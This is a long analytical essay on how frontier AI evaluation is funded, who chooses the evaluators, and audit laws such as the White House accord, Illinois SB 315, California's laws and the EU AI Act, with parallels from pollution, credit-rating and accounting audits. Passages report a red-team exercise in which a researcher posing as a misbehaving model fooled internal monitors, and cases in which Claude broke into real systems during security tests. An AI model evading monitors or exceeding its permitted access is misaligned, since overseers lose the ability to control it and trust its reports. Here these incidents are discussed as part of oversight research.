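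India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that call for auditors to be assigned randomly. But another clause lets companies assign auditors themselves, and the rules leave the method of payment to later guidelines. Auditors must also keep everything they learn about a project confidential. Debadityo Sinha, who leads climate and ecosystems work at the think tank Vidhi Legal, warned in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) that unless the agency in charge of auditors stays independent, it could become "pliant to industry or government pressures".

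The government gave that job to the National Productivity Council in March 2026. By June the council had not yet opened applications for auditors. It had also posted some draft guidelines online by mistake, and its *Corrigendum* asked everyone to disregard them.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate how likely it is to repay. Until around 1970, investors paid for the ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into new securities that needed ratings. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies, find out what rating each was likely to give, and pay only for the ratings it wanted to use.

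Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Issuers' shopping for favourable ratings cannot explain all of these downgrades, because the fall in house prices also surprised people who had no conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a more careful comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

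In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the main credit-rating agencies to charge upfront for reviewing mortgage securities, so that they would earn a fee even if the bank chose another agency. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to these securities. The final law ordered a study of the idea instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never put it into practice, so issuers still choose which agencies rate their securities.

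### The accounting oversight board

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board sets auditing standards, inspects a sample of audits and can fine auditors. It charges listed companies a compulsory fee based on their market value and had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. The fee pays only for overseeing the auditors. Each company still pays its own auditor, though a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor rather than the executives.

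Inspectors continue to find problems. Auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent of those inspected in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. A weak audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

Re-checking works much less well when auditors know which audits the board will inspect, and they have a strong incentive to find out. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of planned inspections from people at the board, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty.

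Three former heads of the SEC had also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The European Union does require it, generally after ten years. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body for AI like the American board, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### Skilled-person reviews

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other financial company to undergo a review by a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm. The authority decides what the review covers. It can approve a reviewer the company proposes or, since 2013, appoint one itself. The company pays in either case.

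A reviewer who wants more of this work needs to satisfy the regulator as well as the company paying for the review. But many reviewers also sell other services to banks, so they still have some reason to avoid a reputation for harshness.

The reports are normally confidential. In 2016, consultants finished one on how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial trouble. The authority published only a summary in 2017, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. A regulator can therefore get an independent assessment without customers learning much from it.

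### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit founded in 1980, studies the effects of vehicle pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry have each paid half of its core budget. Carmakers would benefit from findings that exhaust is less harmful than people fear, and the EPA may want support for its rules, so equal funding makes it harder to accuse the institute of working for either.

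The institute also separates the people who choose a study from those who judge it, because a scientist who championed a study may be reluctant to admit that it failed, even with no financial stake in it. A research committee of outside scientists picks the questions and the investigators. After a study ends, a review committee that had no part in selecting or supervising it writes a critique. The institute publishes the study and the critique together, whatever the result.

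Its best-known work re-examined two studies of air pollution and death. The Harvard Six Cities Study (1993) followed about 8,000 adults and found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. A second study, of about 550,000 people, found a 17 per cent difference between the most and least polluted areas. The EPA relied on both when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

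The institute chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and gave it access to the data. The team checked the records for errors, repeated the original calculations and tried other methods. In 2000 it reported differences of 28 and 18 per cent, almost the same as before. It also found that the link was weaker among better-educated people and that sulphur dioxide might be partly responsible. Critics could no longer plausibly claim that the original researchers had made up the numbers or miscalculated, but the political dispute continued, and members of Congress were still demanding the data in 2013.

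### Safeguards with and without a test

| | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who chooses the question | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Research funders | Researchers, at random | Court and regulator | Reports go to the plant and regulator |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | Rating agency | Agency, if the issuer uses the rating |
| US company audits | Company, plus a levy for oversight | Company | Law and auditing standards | Company publishes the auditor's opinion; the board publishes part of its inspections |
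| Skilled-person reviews | Company | Regulator, or company with its approval | Regulator | Regulator, which seldom does |
| Health Effects Institute | Government and industry | Research committee | Research committee | Institute, whatever the result |

The most common safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the first result check the evaluator's work. Gujarat's engineering colleges, the American board's inspectors and the Health Effects Institute's review committee all do this. Almost as many schemes prevent the company from choosing its evaluator, although American companies choose their own auditors. Only the Health Effects Institute promises to publish every result.

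Only the Gujarat package has had a randomised test. It combined random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee paid from a pool, surprise re-checks and, later, a bonus for accuracy. The case for compulsory auditor rotation, regulator approval, equal funding by opponents and separate review committees rests on experience and plausible reasoning.

The Gujarat method should also work better for evidence that a second team can soon re-check. Two teams can measure the same chimney ten days apart and compare their numbers, whereas it may take years to find out whether a credit rating was too generous. A pooled fund for AI evaluation could easily re-check a standard test if a second team can run it on the same version of the model, but re-checking a judgement about whether a company's safety culture is sound would be much harder.

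## How frontier AI evaluation is paid for in late 2026

Developers pay for most frontier AI evaluation and do most of it themselves. Donors and governments pay for a smaller amount of outside work, and developers hire some outside firms directly. An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to examine an unreleased model, and often to publish its findings.

### Who runs the tests

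Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators worked for several developers, and some had received money from a developer whose models they helped test. The evaluators' funding came from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

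The 68 per cent is a share of evaluations, not of money or effort, so a set of automated questions that takes an afternoon counts as much as a three-month study. The paper also covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclosed. Developers have good reason to mention outside tests, which make a system card more credible, and little reason to list every internal test, so the true internal share is probably higher.

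Developers do not publish what their internal evaluation teams cost, but governments are a little more open about their spending. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, about what the FDA now charges to review two new drugs.

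The best-known evaluator funded by donations is METR, a Californian non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the British institute. Its first large grant, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by TED. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that donations paid for new researchers and an experienced chief operating officer, among other things, but gives no budget.

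Donations can also fall quickly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from tax filings that Redwood Research, a non-profit that tests AI safety methods, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. These figures exaggerate the decline in funding, because American charities often record all of a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. At that rate, the remaining assets would last a little over two years.

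### What rigorous evidence costs

Running a standard benchmark is cheap. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, researchers tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 2025. They made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. That covered model usage but not the researchers' time.

Evaluations cost more when they require human participants. A benchmark score means little to an outsider unless somebody has measured how skilled people do on the same tasks. For one collection of software tasks, METR gathered 563 attempts by people with the relevant skills, which took more than 1,500 hours. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, their pay would total more than $150,000.

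Paying experts to attempt the tasks costs more as the tasks get longer, and METR reports that AI agents now complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. At $100 an hour, one expert attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $20,000. Five attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $3 million, not including the cost of testing any models.

Randomised trials also need people. In a trial published in 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour and decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The tasks took about two hours each, so the programmers' pay came to roughly $74,000. The programmers believed AI had made them faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with the tools of early 2025. METR later had trouble repeating the experiment because some programmers did not want to work without AI. If the people or tasks that benefit most from AI are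 missing from a trial, it will understate how much AI helps, and higher pay only partly fixes that.

Trials of dangerous skills are harder still. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models finished the core tasks, against about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. When so few people succeed, a trial has to be large to find anything. The number needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

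7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. Detecting an increase from 5 to 10 per cent takes about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many in total as Active Site had. All of them need bench space, supervision and weeks of their time. The result also goes out of date faster than a drug trial's does. ALLHAT's findings still apply to the same blood-pressure drugs, but developers have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025.

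Skilled staff are the main cost of studying what happens inside a developer. METR's largest study of this kind, on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has not published the dollar cost, but the work comes to about half a year for one person, or roughly $160,000 if an evaluator costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure).

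Staff at independent evaluators could earn far more at an AI developer. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A charity has no stock to offer, and an independent evaluator cannot let its staff hold a developer's stock. Evaluators therefore rely on people who accept lower pay because they care about the work, and there may not be enough such people if outside evaluation becomes routine.

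### Evaluators that take developers' money

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organization accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though it does accept access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It has a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

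Other evaluators charge for their work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, aims to charge its partners at least as much as an industry consultant would, so that its donors do not subsidise companies. It uses the profits mainly to support its public research, and promises to disclose industry sponsorship.

Epoch has had trouble with this before. In 2024 OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. The contract kept Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI may have had no unfair advantage, but a reader of the score could not have known there was a reason to ask whether it did.

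OpenAI said in 2025 that its payments to outside assessors never depend on their results. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, paying more for favorable results, but assessors may still have reason to please a company that could hire them again. The same was true of the auditors hired by factories in Gujarat, who earned no more for clean readings.

### Evaluators inside the building

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards work. Nuclear power inspectors, by contrast, commonly work on site.

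In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like access (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The same month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

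Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others.

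The Accenture arrangement is closer to an ordinary commercial audit. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation, and report that Accenture is building a full evaluation practice around it. Neither company has published the fee.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture's yearly revenue is about $70 billion, so it hardly needs the fee from one evaluation. But in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in client work. A harsh report on Claude could make that work harder to sell. Skilled-person reviewers of British banks have a similar conflict when they also sell consulting to banks, although the regulator can choose those reviewers.

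### What an unpaid review could establish

Anthropic argued in an August 2026 risk report that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely as of July. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to do so before the embedding programme began, and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

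Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, so the reassurance weakens as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

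The reviewers could also compare Anthropic's public account with its internal one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No outsider could have found this by testing a released model.

The reviewers could not independently check whether the internal report was accurate or complete, so they would have missed any serious incident that Anthropic's staff had overlooked. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight.

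Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case that the company first overlooked. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth case itself, but it did so because it was preparing material for an outsider.

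A reviewer inside the company can test claims directly and learn things that nobody could learn from a risk report alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. For the study, one METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But according to METR, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can usually read an AI model's written reasoning.

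METR has also been critical in its reviews when the evidence was weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and that METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one so readers could see what had changed.

### The study that Anthropic redacted

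The dispute over publication reached a critical point in November 2026. From August to October, METR had studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to notice and fix problems. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration.

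METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Estimates based on benchmark scores alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the assumptions. Readers therefore need the other evidence to understand why METR settled on about two, and much of it is missing.

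In return, METR won the important right to tell readers whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. The published assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the argument has gaps, which customers of FrontierMath's sponsor could not do.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This argument is serious because, if AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing ways to accelerate it could make the problem worse. But Anthropic also gains commercially from keeping the details secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the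 missing evidence would have helped a competitor.

The company had earlier given the public a simpler account than the one its staff had. Its August report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

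Liam Byrne, chair of the British parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information but acknowledging that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

Anthropic could allow METR's analysis to be checked without publishing everything. A second evaluator, perhaps a government one, could repeat the analysis, as the Health Effects Institute did with the confidential pollution data. The second evaluator could then report only whether it reached the same answer.

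### Shared donors, friends and offices

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority there that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access.

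Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

An evaluator that refuses money from AI developers can still receive money from people who have invested in them. METR's donors have included Schmidt Sciences and funders advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the main source of that fund's money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. None of this shows that a donor has influenced a finding.

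METR manages conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure and its own rules. Its policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in each report. METR also says that independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to choose what to study. METR's defenders can point out that few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and that most of them have worked with, studied with or befriended somebody at a developer. They can argue that excluding all these people would leave independent evaluators who are easy to fool.

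METR's published criticism of Anthropic is better evidence of its independence than any policy, but it does not address the complaint about staffing. Six people can read only a tiny fraction of 481 million transcripts, so they need AI models, probably Anthropic's own, to search the transcripts.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluation organisations let companies carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. Drug companies have to do this before approval. Hiring better-paid or more independent evaluators would not shift the burden of proof to AI companies, because that burden depends on what the law requires before release.

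### Dependence without payment

Even a developer that pays an evaluator nothing controls things the evaluator needs. Access to unreleased models and internal records lets METR answer questions that other researchers cannot, which helps it attract donors and staff. Free tokens also save it money. If a developer stopped supplying a project with a hypothetical $100,000 worth of free tokens, the project would be affected much as if a donor had withdrawn $100,000.

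| | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who chooses the question | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Firm that a developer hires | Developer | Developer | Developer, or by agreement | Depends on the contract |
| METR's October review | METR's donors | By agreement | Anthropic's report sets the subject | METR, unless Anthropic vetoes or redacts it |
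| METR's November study | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | By agreement | METR, within the data Anthropic will share | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| METR's tests of DeepSeek models | METR's donors | METR | METR | METR |

METR lists fifteen evaluation reports on its website. It worked with the developer on twelve, which cover models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It did the other three without company involvement, and they cover Chinese models from Qwen and from DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. METR also sometimes tests closed models after release without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's permission to test a model before release or to see how the developer's staff use it.

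A developer's power over a review may affect what the evaluator writes even if the developer never uses it. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. It redacted nothing, and the changes METR made after Anthropic's comments altered none of its conclusions, but the reviewers knew about the veto while they were writing. Readers also cannot tell whether developers have blocked reviews by other evaluators. The November study replaced the veto with a right to redact non-public information, which was an improvement because METR could be sure that its main conclusions would appear.

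Control over publication can distort results even when the tests themselves are sound. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers, before releasing Llama 4. These scores partly reflect luck. If a company tests 20 equally good variants and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be almost two standard deviations too high. The paper cites simulations in which testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. This method can inflate a score without anyone paying the voters, who had no reason to favour Meta.

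Developers can also limit an evaluation by allowing too little time for it. Kalkar and colleagues report that some developers have demanded very fast work and restricted details about the model. If an evaluator finds no dangerous ability after a week of testing, the model may have none, or the evaluator may have needed a month to find it. Evaluators that refuse fees still face this problem, and if they object too strongly, they risk having no access to the next model.

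## Laws and pledges that make AI developers buy audits

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and California has passed two laws to regulate AI auditors. Under nearly all of these measures, the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses and pays | What must become public | Start |
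|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, but six companies have promised one | Developer | Nothing | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Developer | A summary and a redacted report | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer, if it wants an audit | Criteria for auditors, but no audit reports | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Developer, if it wants an audit | A register of auditors | 1 January 2029 |
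| New York RAISE Act | No | – | The developer's own safety documents | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation for companies that sign, with exceptions | Developer | At most a summary | August 2025 |
| European Commission's own evaluations | Developers must cooperate if the Commission orders one | Commission | Nothing | August 2026 |

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives both sets of findings and makes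 sure the company fixes any problems. None of the layers includes publishing the auditor's findings.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino reports.

The signed text had no deadlines, so the administration and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, promised to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for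 finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

These deadlines are in an odd order. The companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably check, and they will write those standards themselves. They could use the extra month to ask the auditors for advice, but an auditor that helps design a control is poorly placed to criticise it later.

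Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that the accord as a whole does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could buy a thorough review and another a narrow one, and both would have kept their promise. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules on who may do them.

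### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, so a well-funded start-up with a powerful model but little revenue would be exempt.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer manages risks from using its models internally and the thresholds, which it sets itself, at which it considers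 a model dangerous.

The developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the size test, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The state decides what the auditor must assess, but the result depends largely on rules that the developer wrote. A company with undemanding thresholds could pass easily, while the auditor would record a failure for a stricter company that missed one of its own targets.

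The audit can still reveal more than whether the company followed its own framework. The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor would therefore have reason to look into a difference like the one between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how fast AI was speeding up its research.

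The Act also entitles the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, which is access that METR has had to negotiate for. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for secrets that a rival or hostile government might steal, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

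Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. It may first redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. In its November study, METR could tell readers whether a conclusion depended on the missing evidence, a right the Illinois Act does not give auditors. The developer sends the state a redacted copy too, so officials may not know much more than the public does.

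The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028. By then, a developer may have replaced the models it was using when the audit began.

The penalty for breaking Illinois's AI safety law is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. If a thorough audit cost $4 million (an invented figure), a developer that cared only about money would do better to skip it and pay the fine. Few large companies would break the law so openly, but they could save nearly as much by hiring a lenient auditor, which the attorney general would find much harder to prove.

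Levi and colleagues explain that developers also pay fees to cover the state's cost of administering the Illinois Act. Like the levy for the American accounting oversight board, the fee pays for public officials, while each company still hires its own auditor. But the Act does not assign any agency to inspect a sample of audits, as the accounting board does.

OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. A developer that already works with outside evaluators loses little from such a law, and its less careful rivals must now bear a similar cost. The companies may also not have expected the audits to be very demanding.

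### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text does not protect developers from lawsuits, although some essays from July 2026 describe the bill that way and say it failed.

The law creates an official status for auditors. A private body that the government designates as qualified to assess AI systems becomes an independent verification organization (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, for example for a conflict of interest or misleading statements in an audit report.

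An IVO may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. It must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any funding changes relevant to its independence. The law does not require it to publish its audits.

No company has to hire an IVO. But if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under the negligence rule, the developer could use a good audit as evidence that it took proper care, and the victim could argue that the audit missed something. This gives developers some reason to buy an audit, and perhaps to prefer an auditor that will give them a clean report.

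An earlier version of the law would have given the state a larger role through a new commission, which the California State Assembly said would publish two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more advanced one for safety. The final law leaves the work to an existing agency, which is to follow existing auditing standards as far as practicable.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out audits covered by the law without registering. The law bars auditors from having interests that would impair their objectivity. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law includes only a ban on seeking or accepting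 such a job while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply for one as soon as their work on the audit ends.

Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove an auditor from its register. But the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, which has no reason to complain about an easy audit, and outsiders may never see the report. The card-security council had the same problem when it relied on feedback from the scanning companies' customers. Complaints are more likely to come from the auditor's own staff, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation for whistleblowing.

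### New York, Virginia and Connecticut

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that developers must pay assessments that help fund the administration of the New York law. The state has placed its new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers will therefore help pay for officials they did not choose, as drug companies do through the FDA's user fees. But those officials will mostly read the developers' own accounts of their safety work.

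Virginia and Connecticut have gone less far than Illinois. A Virginia law, HB 797, requires a state commission to study how to license AI auditors and to recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Connecticut has chosen to run a pilot.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law's requirements for incident reports and independent audits are about as strict or stricter. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have to meet that test if Congress passed it, unless Congress also overrode the state laws.

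### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent evaluators test their models, as well as running their own tests.

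A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, developers might find this exception easy to use.

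The developer appoints the evaluator, and the Code leaves them to agree on payment. The developer must give the Commission's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators. The public gets a summary at most. After release, companies that signed the Code must also give some independent researchers free access to the model, which saves the researchers money but does not pay for their time.

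The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents do not settle whether it complies, or to investigate a large-scale risk. The Commission can appoint its own experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. It pays for these evaluations with public money, because the Act does not charge developers a fee. This is the only measure here in which the developer neither chooses the evaluator nor pays for the evaluation. The Commission could also check the work of evaluators that developers hire by repeating some of their tests.

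The EU's Digital Services Act, which makes very large online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit, has stricter rules for auditors than the Illinois Act. The auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to sell it any in the following 12, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The Illinois Act bars the developer and its auditor only from having "a financial interest in the other party". It does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that earns money by helping customers use a developer's models could also audit that developer.

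### Reasons to leave the choice to developers

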